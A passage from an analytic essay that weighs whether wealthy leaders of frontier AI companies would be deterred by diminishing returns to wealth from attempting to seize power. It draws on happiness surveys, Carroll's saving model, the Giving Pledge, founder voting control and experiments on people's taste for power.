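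No survey could settle the matter for billionaires. To detect a difference of 0.25 points reliably, researchers would need about 300 people with $10 billion and another 300 with $20 billion. To detect a difference of 0.02 points, they would need around 50,000 in each group. Altrata's *Billionaire Census 2026* (2026) counts only 3,795 billionaires worldwide, most of them far below $10 billion. Few of them answer surveys. Even UBS, a bank with billionaire clients, got only 87 of them to take part in the survey for its *Billionaire Ambitions Report 2025* (2025). Econlib (2014) describes a 2007 Gallup poll in which only eight respondents had a family income above $500,000, and all eight were "very happy".

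Killingsworth told CBS News that it was "hard to say" whether happiness levels off at some level of wealth. He added that the answer matters little for most purposes because so few people are that rich. His point is reasonable for tax policy, but the argument from wealth is only about those few people.

The scores allow a rough break-even calculation, if points on the scale are equal units of welfare and money causes the differences. Suppose that success would raise a leader from 5.8 to a perfect 7, and that failure would lower them to 4.6, the score of someone earning $100,000. The gain and loss would be equal, so the leader should want at least even odds. But a perfect 7 is a generous assumption. If success added 0.1 points, which is more than the difference between the *Forbes* list and the lowest group of millionaires, the leader should want at least a 92 percent chance of success. Prison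 would presumably leave them well below 4.6, which would raise both thresholds.

### Whether money is the cause

All of these surveys compare different people at one time, so they cannot show that money made the rich more satisfied. Cheerful people may be better at getting rich. idw reports that German millionaires are more emotionally stable, outgoing and willing to take risks than other people, and emotional stability alone could raise their satisfaction ratings.

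Diener and colleagues suspected that their rich respondents' work contributed more to their satisfaction than what the money bought, since many had probably spent decades on absorbing projects. Later surveys of millionaires fit this idea, though weakly. After adjusting for wealth and background, Donnelly and colleagues found that people who named only earned sources of wealth averaged 5.88 out of 7, compared with 5.66 for those who named only inheritance or marriage. The second survey showed a similar gap, 7.89 against 7.66 out of 10. Earners and inheritors may also differ in other ways, such as conscientiousness.

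If work is the main source of a leader's satisfaction, more money would add even less satisfaction than the surveys suggest, which supports premise 1. Losing the company would also reduce that satisfaction more than losing the fortune would, which supports premise 4. But someone who enjoys large projects may be drawn to power for the projects it makes possible, and no personal fortune would remove that attraction.

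Lotteries give better evidence about cause because chance decides who gets the money. *More evidence that money can't buy happiness* (2022), a post on an economics blog, describes a study of Swedish lottery winners. Their life satisfaction rose and stayed higher, but their happiness and mental health did not improve. So money probably causes some of the difference in life satisfaction, at least for people who start with ordinary means. Lottery prizes are far too small to show how another billion would affect a billionaire's life satisfaction.

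Killingsworth thinks money helps mainly by giving people control over their lives. In his 2021 data, answers to a question about feeling in control accounted for 74 percent of the link between income and moment-to-moment happiness. A billionaire already has nearly all the control over daily life that money can buy. The question did not cover control over other people, which is a different thing.

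### Satisfaction and motivation

Killingsworth also treats people's behavior as evidence about their happiness. If extra money did less and less for the wealthy, he told Knowledge at Wharton, "we'd expect them to eventually stop chasing higher incomes". This inference depends on premise 2, that people pursue what adds to their welfare. But people may chase money because they misjudge what it will do for them, or because they want something else that comes with it.

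His November 2025 study of nearly 30,000 employed Americans, described in Knowledge at Wharton's *More Money Makes People Happier but Not at Work*, found that higher earners were happier outside work but generally no happier while working. They also tended to work longer hours, which left less time to enjoy the money. People earning between $200,000 and $600,000 were an exception and reported the most happiness at work, perhaps because they had more control over their work. The German millionaires who worked put in about 10 more hours a week than other workers, but *Time Use and Happiness of Millionaires*, by Smeets, Whillans and colleagues, found that wealthy Dutch people spent as much time working as the general population.

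The clearest evidence of misjudgement comes from Donnelly and colleagues, who asked people in their second survey how much more wealth they would need to be one point happier out of 10. About 37 percent said that no increase would make them that much happier, while 48 percent said that doubling their wealth, or less, would be enough. Among the people surveyed, those worth $10 million or more were at least five times as rich as those worth less than $2 million, but only 0.22 points happier. Unless money raises happiness far more than that comparison suggests, many millionaires greatly overestimate what more of it would do for them. Someone who makes the same mistake about a vast fortune could take risks for it that premise 1 would not justify.

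The survey then asked how much more wealth it would take to reach a perfect 10. This question went only to the 887 people who had rated their happiness at 8 or below and believed that more wealth would raise it. Of these, 27 percent chose ten times their present wealth, 24 percent five times and 23 percent double. Only 13 percent said that no increase would be enough. Richer and poorer millionaires did not differ reliably in their answers, so the extra sum people thought they needed grew roughly in proportion to what they already had.

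## Why billionaires keep accumulating wealth and control

Many people who have several billion dollars still want more, although premise 2 implies that they should lose interest if another billion adds almost nothing to their welfare. The economist Christopher Carroll looked for the reason in *Why Do the Rich Save So Much?* (2000), using four US surveys of household finances from 1983 to 1995, tax records, and what rich people have said about themselves.

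### Saving for later, or for the children

Economists usually start from the life-cycle model, in which people save while they earn and spend the savings before they die. Carroll found that a detailed version of this model roughly matches the average wealth of American households only because two errors cancel out. It predicts too much wealth for the typical household and far too little for the richest 1 percent. Assuming that rich people are unusually patient raises the prediction for the richest, but it remains far too low.

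The behaviour of rich people in old age doesn't fit the model either. Someone who wants to spend everything should buy an annuity, which pays an income for life and nothing afterwards. The average household over 65 held about 55 percent of its wealth in this form, counting state pensions and the family home, while the richest 1 percent held 10 percent. Carroll accepts that this isn't conclusive, since annuities may be poor value and old people may want cash for a medical emergency. Even so, the rich should start to run down their fortunes by about age 80, and the surveys showed no noticeable decline.

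Few of the very rich say they are saving for their children. In the 1992 survey, only 2 percent of the richest 1 percent called leaving an inheritance their most important reason for saving, and only 4 percent put it among their top five. Eight wealthy people in a focus group discussed saving for three hours without mentioning inheritance. Elon Musk apparently doesn't see his heirs as the obvious recipients of his fortune either. When the investor Peter Thiel urged him not to leave it to charity, Musk replied, by Thiel's account in Fortune (2025), "What am I supposed to do—give it to my children?"

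Carroll compared how parents and childless people behave, which is better evidence than what they say. If the rich save for their children, those without children should spend more freely. Yet essentially none of the wealthy, elderly, childless people in the surveys said they had spent more than their income in the past year, compared with 23 percent of those with children. The childless group was small, and some of the parents' spending may have been gifts to their children. But tax records for people who died in 1982 show that the childless left about as much as parents did.

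### A model in which people value wealth itself

Carroll's alternative is that people get something from wealth they never spend. In his model, a person with lifetime resources w chooses how much to spend, c, so as to maximise:

c^(1−ρ) / (1 − ρ) + (w − c + γ)^(1−α) / (1 − α)

The left-hand term is the utility of spending, and ρ (rho) does the job that η did earlier. The right-hand term is the utility of the wealth left over, w − c, and α (alpha) sets how fast that falls. The constant γ (gamma) keeps the value of the first unspent dollar finite, so people of modest means may sensibly keep nothing. The best choice is the one at which the last dollar spent and the last dollar kept are worth the same:

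c^(−ρ) = (w − c + γ)^(−α)

If ρ is larger than α, spending loses its appeal faster than owning does. Wealth is then a luxury good, which takes up a growing share of a person's resources as they get richer. In Carroll's example, where ρ = 2, α = 1 and γ = 1, people with resources of 1 or less spend everything.

| Resources, as a multiple of the threshold | Amount spent | Share kept |
|---|---|---|
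| 1 | 1 | 0% |
| 10 | 2.9 | 71% |
| 100 | 9.6 | 90% |
| 10,000 | 99.5 | 99% |

If the threshold were $1 million, someone with $10 billion would spend about $100 million in a lifetime and keep the rest. Carroll points out that this takes only a modest liking for owning things, not overwhelming greed, as long as that liking fades more slowly than the liking for spending.

In Carroll's model, premise 1 can be true of everything a rich person consumes, and that person can still have a reason to want more. The model also lowers the chance of success that a leader with $10 billion should demand before gambling for $100 trillion. At an η of 2, that chance was 99.999 percent. With Carroll's numbers and a threshold of $1 million, the break-even probability is 68 percent, because the utility of unspent wealth has no ceiling. With a threshold of $10 million it is 92 percent, since falling to $100,000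 would then hurt much more. These figures are only illustrative, because Carroll chose his values to make the equation easy to solve and was explaining saving rather than gambling.

The economist Joan Robinson complained that one can invent a utility function to fit any behaviour. Carroll answers this complaint by quoting rich people. The oil magnate H. L. Hunt called money a way of keeping score, and the railway owner Cornelius Vanderbilt said that giving away surplus money meant giving away control. These quotations can't show how common such attitudes are, but they make the model less arbitrary.

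A bigger difficulty for predicting a seizure of power is that very different motives lead people to save in the same way. Carroll himself says this about love of money, pride in a job well done, status, power and philanthropy. Wanting to fund an enormously expensive project, such as Musk's plans for Mars, would have the same effect. Ruling a country would be worth a great deal to someone who accumulates wealth for power, but perhaps nothing to someone who enjoys being good at business.

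### The Giving Pledge

Bill Gates, Melinda French Gates and Warren Buffett started the Giving Pledge in 2010. Its signers promise to give at least half of their wealth to charity, during their lives or at death. In July 2025, the Institute for Policy Studies, a progressive think tank, reviewed the results in *The Giving Pledge at 15*. Of the 57 American individuals, couples and families who signed in the first year, 32 were still billionaires, 11 had dropped below a billion dollars and 14 had died.

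The 32 were worth a combined $908 billion, 283 percent more than in 2010, or 166 percent more after inflation. Only three had become poorer. The wealth of Mark Zuckerberg and his wife, Priscilla Chan, had risen by more than 4,000 percent. The institute judged whether signers had kept their promise by dividing their gifts by the sum of those gifts and their remaining wealth. Laura and John Arnold, who had given $4.76 billion and had $2.93 billion left, were the only living signers who had given more than half. Of the 22 American signers from any year who had died, eight had given half or more.

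The promise allows for gifts at death, so no living signer has broken it. Estates also take years to settle. Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft and an early signer, died in 2018, and his estate paid out a $3.1 billion bequest seven years later, according to Fortune's *American giving hit $617 billion in 2025* (2026). Some of the 22 estates were still being settled when the institute counted them.

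Rising share prices explain a good deal more. Chuck Collins, a co-author of the review, said in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Is the Giving Pledge Living Up to Its Potential?* (2025) that the growth of these fortunes was "not the fault of the billionaires". MacKenzie Scott has given away $26 billion, yet *George Soros never signed the Giving Pledge* (Lake, 2026) reports that her wealth keeps growing because of the Amazon shares she still owns.

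The institute's measure also makes early givers look stingy. If someone with $10 billion gave away half in 2010 and the other half then grew to $20 billion, they would be counted as having given only 20 percent. The growth figures imply that the 32 were worth about $237 billion in 2010. The original signers have given some $206 billion in all, which is a lot compared with that wealth, though the total includes gifts by signers who have since died and more than $60 billion from Buffett alone.

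Still, share prices don't explain why so many signers kept their shares. A founder who gives away half their shares gives up half their fortune, whatever the price does next. If spare billions meant nothing to their owners, one would expect them to give the money away faster. Carroll's model would predict this delay. The delay doesn't prove that the signers are attached to their wealth, though, because good uses for billions are hard to find and it is easy to put off giving until death.

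Recent news does not suggest that the rich are becoming more eager to give. Larry Ellison of Oracle has amended his Giving Pledge and Brian Armstrong of Coinbase withdrew in 2024, according to Newser's *Billionaires Are Starting to Cool to the Giving Pledge*. Thiel has privately urged about a dozen signers to leave. Jeff Bezos, who never signed, gave away $629 million of Amazon stock in 2026, less than 0.3 percent of his stake (John 2026, *Jeff Bezos gave away $629 million in Amazon stock in 2026*). An ordinary day's rise in the share price could replace that amount. But George Soros never signed either, and Forbes estimates he has given away 76 percent of his fortune.

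The institute's fulfilment figures count gifts to foundations, and the Arnolds' money went mostly to their own foundation, although a Pledge spokesperson called the review misleading for leaving such gifts out. The institute objects that about 80 percent of the original signers' giving went to private foundations, many under family control. These donors can no longer spend the money on themselves, but they can often still decide how it is used.

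### Votes without money

Shares carry votes as well as a claim on profits, so founders who sell or give away their shares normally lose control of the company too. But Anthropic's seven co-founders, who have each pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, can do so without losing their majority vote, according to the company's 26 October 2026 filing to go public, as reported by Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The seven are members of Founder LLC, which owns a single special share with 50.1 percent of the voting power, according to Wise (2026) in *Anthropic IPO Live*.

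If premise 1 is right, the founders would lose little personal comfort by keeping the pledge. At an η of 1.5, the utility lost by giving away four-fifths of a $10 billion fortune is only 0.4 percent of the utility lost by falling from $10 billion to $100,000. The founders still promised far more than most billionaires do, but they did not promise to give up their voting power, and the record of the Giving Pledge is a reason to wait and see whether they transfer the money.

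That vote has limits. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold Anthropic stock, elects a majority of the board, and boards appoint and dismiss chief executives. The seven hold the special share together, so Dario Amodei alone does not own a majority vote. Their control ends if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days.

It is harder to say how firmly the trust can restrain the founders. Its power has no end date, but it can be amended. Shortly before the filing, loops (2026) noted in the LessWrong post *Anthropic's corporate structure* that the trust agreement is not public and that the trustees elect their own successors.

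Musk also wants voting power, and has said so openly. In October 2025 Tesla's shareholders were considering a plan to award him up to $1 trillion in stock if the company met certain targets, including a market value of $8.5 trillion. The plan could raise his stake from about 13 percent to nearly 29 percent. "It's called compensation, but it's not like I'm going to go spend the money," he told investors, according to Fortune (2025). He said he wanted a strong influence over the "robot army" Tesla was going to build.

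Musk's explanation that his trillion-dollar pay package isn't about the money fits Tesla's situation, though he has an obvious reason to say it. KTVU's *Musk pleads with Tesla investors to approve his massive $1T pay package* reports that Musk said Tesla could not create shares with extra votes now that it was public, whereas Google and Meta had created theirs before going public. He therefore needed more Tesla stock to get more votes. At SpaceX, which now owns xAI, he already had extra votes when the company went public in June 2026.

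Musk also put a limit on the control he wanted. He told shareholders that they should still be able to dismiss him if he lost his mind, according to Fox Business' *Musk pleads with Tesla investors to approve his massive $1T pay package*. About 25 percent of the votes would be enough for him, according to Electrek (2025). Taken at face value, this means his desire for control can be satisfied, at least within one company. It was also a sensible thing to tell shareholders before they voted on the pay package. *Control of Tesla Is at Stake* (Ewing, 2025) describes how some investors thought the package would give him too much sway, while his supporters warned that he might quit without it. Shareholders approved it that November.

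Sam Altman runs OpenAI without a large stake or the votes that would come with it. Asked about this in June 2023, he said he had "enough money" but still got "a lot of selfish benefit" from the job, including impact and access (Fortune, 2023). In September 2024 the press reported that OpenAI was considering giving him a 7 percent stake, but he told staff there were no current plans for one (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024). In February 2026 he still had no equity and a salary of about $76,000, according to *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average* (Fore, 2026).

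Altman's position shows that control can depend largely on something other than shares. OpenAI's board dismissed him in November 2023 and took him back within days, without a shareholder vote, after most of the staff threatened to leave. If impact and access are part of his welfare, we can't use premise 1, which concerns only money, to judge how much more of them he might want.

### What founders pay to stay in charge

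In most start-ups, keeping control costs founders money. *The Throne vs. the Kingdom* (Wasserman, 2017) estimated how much from surveys of 6,130 American technology and life-science companies between 2005 and 2012. Each company got one point if a founder was still chief executive and another if founders and other insiders held most of the board seats. The study compared all the companies with one another. It also tracked those that had answered more than once, which removes the effect of lasting differences in business quality.

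When Wasserman followed the same firms over time, a company was worth 17.1 percent more for each level of control its founders had given up. When he compared all the firms, the figure was 22.0 percent. He presents these figures as the loss in value from each level of control founders kept, but his coefficients imply losses of 14.6 and 18.0 percent. Companies whose founders kept both the top job and control of the board were therefore worth 27 to 33 percent less than those whose founders had given up both. Companies two years old or younger showed no significant effect, perhaps because the product's inventor is often still the best person to run the firm.

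His explanation is that a growing company needs investors and experienced people, who want shares and board seats in return. Lew Cirne, the founder of Wily Technology, gave investors three of the five seats on his board, which later replaced him as chief executive. The company then sold for $375 million. Cirne said he could never have achieved that himself, but he painfully regretted losing his position. At his next company, New Relic, he used his own money for as long as he could and kept control, even at the expense of the company's value. Carroll's model predicts this behavior in a newly rich person if control is the luxury.

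The study measures the value of the company and leaves the value of founders' own stakes to later research, so it doesn't establish that founders sacrifice their own wealth for control. A founder who keeps half of a company worth $80 million is richer than one who keeps a fifth of a company worth $100 million. Wasserman also observed founders' decisions but not their motives, and some founders may have kept control only because they couldn't attract good investors. The typical company in his data had 26 employees.

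Frontier AI companies may not face the same trade-off between money and control. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from its public offering and a concurrent private share sale, even though the buyers got almost no control. When investors are that keen, founders can have both the money and the votes, so keeping the votes is weaker evidence of how much they would give up for control.

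### Protecting a mission or wanting control

Founders generally say that control protects the company's purpose from investors. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) suggests that Anthropic's arrangement could shield long-term research from demands for quick profits, while also concentrating authority in a small group. The case for founders' voting control is stronger than usual in AI, because a company might have to delay a profitable product that is dangerous. The less flattering explanation is that founders like being in charge and would want voting control whatever the company did.

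One way to tell a desire to protect the mission from a desire for control is to ask whether a founder accepts being dismissed by people who share the mission. A founder who only wants to keep investors out should be content with an independent board that can do this. Anthropic's trust is evidence of that attitude, since it gives outsiders the power to choose most of the directors. Protecting the mission could also require the founders to have 50.1 percent of the other votes, because shareholders vote on matters such as mergers. Musk's remark about being fired if he went insane suggests that he cares about the mission, but his objection to being ousted on the advice of firms he despises suggests that he wants control, unless he thinks that only he can be trusted with the robots.

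Many founders probably have both motives and couldn't say how much each contributes. Whatever the mix, they work hard for something that adds little to their personal consumption, so diminishing returns to wealth are a poor guide to what they will do. A sincere belief in the mission isn't necessarily reassuring, because a founder who thinks the mission depends on their own control has a principled reason to resist giving up that control.

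None of this shows that they would break the law for more. Buying or negotiating for votes is legal and carries little risk, and a leader with secure votes already has much of what someone who loves control wants. The danger may come from a leader who is about to lose those votes. In the earlier example, a leader who valued ruling a country at 30 units and running the company at 25 needed a 72 percent chance of success to break even. If the leader expects to lose the company anyway, those 25 units are no longer at stake, and the required chance drops to 23 percent. Secure voting control removes this reason to gamble, although it also leaves founders with one less check on their power.

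## The desire for power as an end in itself

Founders who hold on to control may want it to protect a mission, or they may simply like having it. If they like having it, premise 3 fails, because ruling a country would give them something that money cannot buy. *Who wants Power?* (Gomez-Martinez and Herz, 2025) takes this distinction from the philosopher Bertrand Russell. Russell wrote in 1938 that people who want power as a means first want something else, such as a new law, and then seek a position that would let them get it. People who want power as an end, he wrote, adopt whatever programme seems most likely to bring it.

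The word "power" covers several things that a leader might want separately. Power over others is the ability to decide what happens to them, whether or not they agree. Autonomy is freedom from other people's control. Influence is any effect on what others do, including persuasion that they are free to ignore. A lab leader who talks a senator into backing a bill has influence, one who can safely ignore the senator has autonomy, and a ruler who can dismiss the senator has power over the senator. Wealth buys a lot of autonomy and some influence, but little lawful power over anyone except the owner's employees. Psychologists also speak of "power to", the capacity to get things done, which *Individual power in human motivation* (Carvalho and Conde, 2024) lists alongside "power over". A founder who mainly wants to build things may want only "power to".

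### Paying to keep the right to decide

*The Lure of Authority* (Fehr, Herz and Wilkening, 2013) tested whether people will lose money to stay in charge. The experiment paired "principals" with "agents", mostly students in Zurich, and each pair had to pick one of 36 cards. One card lay face up and paid both players 10 points. Of the 35 face-down cards, one was best for the principal, another was best for the agent, and 33 paid nothing. Each player could pay for a chance to learn what all the cards were worth, and paying more raised that chance. The principal started with the right to pick the card but could give that right to the agent before either of them bought information.

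In two versions of the game, principals had good reason to hand over the right to choose. Their own best card paid them 40 points and the agent's best card paid them 35, so they lost little if the agent chose, and an agent in charge had more reason to search. Principals who cared only about money, and expected agents to do the same, would always have delegated. The actual principals delegated 35.5 percent of the time in one version and 42.7 percent in the other. Those who delegated earned 30 and 45 percent more, respectively, than those who kept control.

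The principals who delegated may have differed from the rest, so these gaps don't measure exactly how much principals gave up to keep authority. But Fehr and colleagues also asked principals how hard they expected agents to search. Given those expectations, and assuming sensible play afterwards, principals would have done better by delegating in 68 percent of the cases where they kept control in one version and 92 percent in the other. Practice didn't solve the problem, since principals in a separate 50-round game still delegated only 56.5 percent of the time over the last 25 rounds.

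Principals' dislike of being overruled seems to explain much of this. Some principals handed over the right to choose, learned what the cards were worth, and then saw the agent pick a different card from the one they wanted. They were less likely to delegate in the next round than principals who had learned nothing, although the agent's card paid both groups the same. In another version, principals could never learn the values, so an agent could not knowingly go against them. More principals delegated in that version, even though delegating was less profitable.

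Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, also found that people value the right to decide beyond the money it brings. In both experiments, however, the person in charge determined their own pay as well as someone else's, so the results can't distinguish a wish to run one's own affairs from a wish to run other people's.

Experiments that separate these wishes mostly point to the first. Neri and Rommeswinkel, in *Decision Rights*, found that most participants valued the right to decide because they disliked interference from others, not because they enjoyed power over them. *On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights* (2020) describes experiments in France and Japan that tested for desires for independence, power and self-reliance. Only the desire for self-reliance had a significant effect. Some people would rather not decide at all. In *Delegation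 and Motivation*, a study of 130 people by Angst and Borowiecki (2011), agents found the right to decide a burden.

So the decision-rights experiments weaken premise 3 less than they first seem to. They are better evidence of how a leader might react when a board or regulator is about to overrule them than of whether the leader would enjoy ruling a country.

### Paying for power over other people

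To test whether people value power over others for its own sake, an experiment has to ensure that they gain nothing else from it. In *Preferences for Power*, Pikulina and Tergiman let people pay a fixed fee to set another player's earnings anywhere from nothing to $16.30. A substantial fraction accepted lower earnings in exchange for this power.

Some people might pay for power over another player because they want to help or hurt that player, not because they want to be in charge. Gidseg (2025), in *The Allures of Power*, tested for this. Each player in a pair had $12.30, and one of them could spend up to $2 on the ability to change the other's earnings. Spending more widened the range of possible changes. In a second game, the money bought control only over the partner's "points", which were worth nothing. Many players spent as much on the points as on real earnings, and they often bought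 a wider range than they went on to use. It made no difference whether the partner would learn what they had done. They apparently liked having the options.

*Allures of Power Data*, a summary of the same research, reports that 86 percent of the players showed a taste for power in itself by at least one criterion. That is a generous count, since meeting any one of the criteria was enough.

Gomez-Martinez and Herz used a stricter test on a broader group, 1,800 adults in the United States, Mexico, Britain, Germany, Poland and Portugal. Each participant first chose repeatedly between two ways of dividing points between two strangers, until the researchers found a pair of divisions that the participant thought equally good. The participant was then matched with two new strangers and could either choose between those same divisions or let someone else choose. Participants didn't mind which division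 the strangers got, and their own earnings didn't depend on it, so their only reason to pay for the choice was to be the one who made it.

The method worked for 1,514 people, of whom 41.4 percent would give up points to choose, 39.8 percent would give up nothing either way, and 18.8 percent would give up points to avoid choosing. Those who wanted the power gave up an average of 8.2 percent of their 2,000 points. The average across everyone, including those who gave up points to avoid choosing, was 2.5 percent.

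A taste for power over others is therefore common, and not only among students. Its strength is unclear because the stakes were tiny. At the study's exchange rate, 2.5 percent of the points came to about four pence. If people would give up the same share of any fortune, someone with $10 billion would pay $250 million for such a power. But four pence may simply be what choosing between two small payments is worth to people, in which case we could not infer from it what a billionaire would pay.

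If we generously assume that a leader would give up 8.2 percent of all their wealth to hold power, that power is worth about 0.09 units of logarithmic utility. Adding this to the gamble for $100 trillion lowers the break-even probability by only about 0.2 percentage points. Ruling a country would have to be worth more than 200 times as much to reach the V of 20 that cut the threshold to 28 percent in the earlier example. It might well be, since a ruler decides far more than the participants did when they split a few pounds between two strangers, but we cannot learn that from the experiments. The experiments also leave out everything that makes a seizure of power repellent. The experimenter offered the power openly, nobody resisted, and nobody had to lie or threaten anyone to get it.

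Leaders also already hold a good deal of power, unlike these participants. In another experiment, players who could decide how to divide a sum of money demanded more money to give up that role than other players would pay to get it. If leaders feel the same way, they will fight harder to keep the control they have than to acquire more.

### Whether autonomy satisfies the desire for power

If people seek power to escape the power of others, wealth could satisfy them. *It's All About Control*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes work by M. Ena Inesi of London Business School and her co-authors, who suspected that power and choice serve the same need for personal control. They found that people who lacked power wanted more choice, and that people with plenty of choice strove less for power.

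Psychologists later ran nine studies in Europe, the United States and India to find out whether people want power for influence over others or for autonomy, meaning freedom from others' influence. The more people experienced their power as autonomy, the more they desired power, but experiencing it as influence was not linked to a greater desire for it. Gaining autonomy also reduced people's desire for power, while gaining influence did not.

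This result considerably strengthens the argument from wealth. If most people want power for the autonomy it brings, billionaires, who already have autonomy, should care less about power than most people do. Seizing power would also be a poor way to gain more autonomy, since a ruler who took power by force would have to live under guard.

Running a frontier AI company leaves a person less free than simply being rich does. In a survey of 800 people in the United States, Britain, Germany and India, and another of 200 people about their everyday lives, psychologists found that influence and autonomy are less closely linked as power increases. A chief executive answers to investors, regulators and a board that can dismiss them, as OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023. A leader who expected the government to take over the company might see seizing power as a way to avoid being controlled,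 even if private life offered more freedom than they could ever use.

A bigger problem for the argument is that anyone with $10 billion who mainly wanted autonomy could resign. Many rich founders do leave, and the autonomy studies may describe them well. Those who stay in a demanding job they could afford to leave presumably want something else from it. They might want the work itself, but they might also want influence, and in the nine studies more influence did not reduce the desire for power.

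### From typical people to those who would attempt a seizure

The average person's desire for power, even if measured perfectly, would be a poor guide to that of lab leaders, because people have to want authority, or at least tolerate it, to spend decades acquiring it. But seizing power is a further step that most leaders may never consider.

In a laboratory study, Gomez-Martinez and Herz found that participants who paid more for power gave less weight to equality when dividing money. They were also more supportive of rule by a strong leader or the army, and less supportive of democracy. These links held after controlling for income, education and broad personality traits. They are only correlations, though, and people can favour strong leaders in a survey without wanting to overthrow a government.

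Gidseg sorted players by what they did with the power they bought.

| Type | Share of players | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Capricious | 37% | Raised the partner's earnings at least once and lowered them at least once |
| Benevolent | 28% | Bought power and never lowered the partner's earnings |
| Selfish | 24% | Bought power once or not at all |
| Malevolent | 10% | Bought power and never raised the partner's earnings |

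The malevolent players spent as much on power as the capricious ones. About a third of the selfish players bought power once, and those who did always raised their partner's earnings, by more than any other type did. Gidseg suggests that selfish players might make the best holders of power, although they are unlikely to seek it. Personality questionnaires did little to identify the types. The only robust result was that more open or more agreeable people tended to spend more on power, which is not what one would expect of aspiring dictators.

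There is less evidence about chief executives themselves. Psychologists report that people with a desire to dominate are overrepresented at the top of hierarchies. But a trait could be twice as common among executives as among other people and still be rare, and holding power may strengthen the desire for it. Few chief executives take personality tests for research, so researchers have sometimes relied on signs such as the size of the executive's photograph in the annual report, though the publicity department may have chosen the photograph. Researchers also dispute how to measure power, and *Interpersonal Power* (Sturm and Antonakis, 2014) devotes part of its review to criticising existing measures. There are too few leaders of frontier AI companies for a statistical study of them to find much.

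Davidson is more concerned with the last step, from leading a company to seizing power. In Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, he argues that AI should be compared with someone who has decided to take over, rather than with a random person. Such people are more likely than average to have "dark triad" traits (narcissism, psychopathy and a readiness to manipulate others), and they may also be vengeful or sadistic. He adds that whether someone seizes power depends more on their respect for law, property and other people's freedom than on their long-term goals. This respect is part of what Carlsmith calls inhibition, and a leader who lacks it may need only a modest desire for power to attempt a takeover.

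Davidson also sees a reason for hope about how people with dark traits would rule. They often mistreat others because it gets them something, and a secure ruler with abundant wealth would have less to gain from it. But this is no reason to think they would refrain from seizing power.

From his main point, about selection, we can infer what kind of person to expect if a leader attempts a seizure, but very little about how likely an attempt is. Suppose that one leader in ten had strong dark traits, and that these leaders were 20 times as likely as the others to try. About 69 percent of attempts would come from that tenth of leaders, whether an ordinary leader's chance of trying was one in a hundred or one in a million.

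80,000 Hours agrees that people willing to seize power would probably have other bad traits. But it also considers whether someone might take power reluctantly, because others were racing to build unsafe AI and concentrated power seemed the lesser evil. It thinks this is possible but not particularly compelling. A reluctant ruler might well govern better than one who enjoyed domination, but is just as much of a problem for the argument from wealth, because a comfortable life would not dissuade someone who believed the alternative was disaster.

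Selection matters all the more because it takes only one person to attempt a seizure, and small individual chances add up across a group, as they did with Barnett's estimates. Imagine six leaders, each with a 5 percent chance of having a motive strong enough to outweigh everything they stand to lose. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one has such a motive is:

1 − 0.95^6 ≈ 0.26

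The 5 percent is invented. At 20 percent, the answer would be about 74 percent.

The leaders' motives are probably not independent either. The leaders work in the same industry, know one another and have come through similar selection, so if one has the motive, the others are more likely to have it. If either all six have it or none does, the chance that at least one has it falls to 5 percent. That chance is highest, at 30 percent, if no two leaders ever have the motive together. Rivalry could also raise each leader's chance of having the motive above 5 percent, if seeing ambition in one made the others more ambitious.

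A leader with a strong motive to seize power would still need a workable plan and the willingness to carry it out. The argument from wealth is meant to make those further questions unnecessary by showing that leaders would not want to try. It succeeds only if it holds for all six leaders, including the one who likes power most.

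## Political spending and government roles of technology leaders, 2024 to 2026

Very rich people can seek power lawfully by running for office, taking a government post or paying for other people's campaigns. Much of this activity leaves a public record, which may indicate how much a billionaire would give up for power, something laboratory games cannot show.

### How often billionaires enter politics

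Krcmaric, Nelson and Roberts, in *Billionaire Politicians*, traced the political careers of 2,072 people on the *Forbes* list of billionaires. Of these, 242 (11.7 percent) had sought or held a formal office, such as a seat in a legislature, a cabinet post or an ambassadorship, and all but eight of the 242 had held one. A rate of 11.7 percent is high even for an elite. Among Americans in fields that produce many politicians, such as law and business, fewer than 4 percent of those who have considered running do so.

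The count leaves out campaign officials and members of advisory councils, who would have added at least 89 people and raised the share to about 16 percent. It also leaves out 37 people who were in politics before they became rich, and *Forbes* omits rulers and royals whose fortunes are tied to their power. So the figure describes people who became rich first and then went into politics, as a lab leader would.

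The rate is about 29 percent in autocracies and about 5 percent in democracies. China accounts for 116 of the 242, and excluding it lowers the worldwide rate to about 7 percent. The rate in the United States is 3.7 percent, or 21 of 569 billionaires.

Krcmaric and colleagues suggest that billionaires in autocracies take office largely to protect their money. Mikhail Khodorkovsky, once the richest man in Russia, fell out with Vladimir Putin's government, spent a decade in prison and came out with a tiny fraction of his fortune. A seat in China's parliament carries little formal power but brings valuable contacts. In a democracy, a billionaire can usually get a policy by funding the politicians who favour it, without the time and scrutiny of running for office. The hedge fund manager Bill Ackman said that even a presidential campaign would cost a donor "just one quarter's dividend".

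The American figure is ambiguous evidence for the argument from wealth. Few American billionaires ran for office, although almost any billionaire could afford to and those in the study won 80 percent of the direct elections they entered. They may not have wanted political power, or they may already have had as much as they wanted. The figures for autocracies suggest that the security of a fortune matters too. A rich person whose position depends on a ruler's goodwill has a reason to seek office other than enjoying it.

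Billionaires who enter politics tend to be serious about it. Three-quarters of the posts they sought or held were national, and over 60 percent of these billionaires sought or held more than one post. They sometimes enter government in groups. Kalyanpur notes in *The Price of Power* that 13 of the 100 richest people in Thailand joined the administration of the telecoms tycoon Thaksin Shinawatra.

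### Musk's spending and his time in government

Elon Musk has gone further into politics than any other lab leader. In the 2024 elections he gave about $290 million, mostly to help elect Donald Trump and other Republicans. Much of it went to America PAC, a super PAC he founded, which sent canvassers door to door. Super PACs may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't give money to candidates or coordinate their spending with them, though they may work with campaigns on some efforts to turn out voters. Musk also appeared beside Trump at rallies.

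From January to May 2025, Musk led the Department of Government Efficiency, which cut staff and spending across federal agencies. This role might not count as an office under the rules of *Billionaire Politicians*, because the White House told a court that he was a senior adviser with no formal authority to make decisions. He plainly had a great deal of influence, so a count of formal offices can miss important cases.

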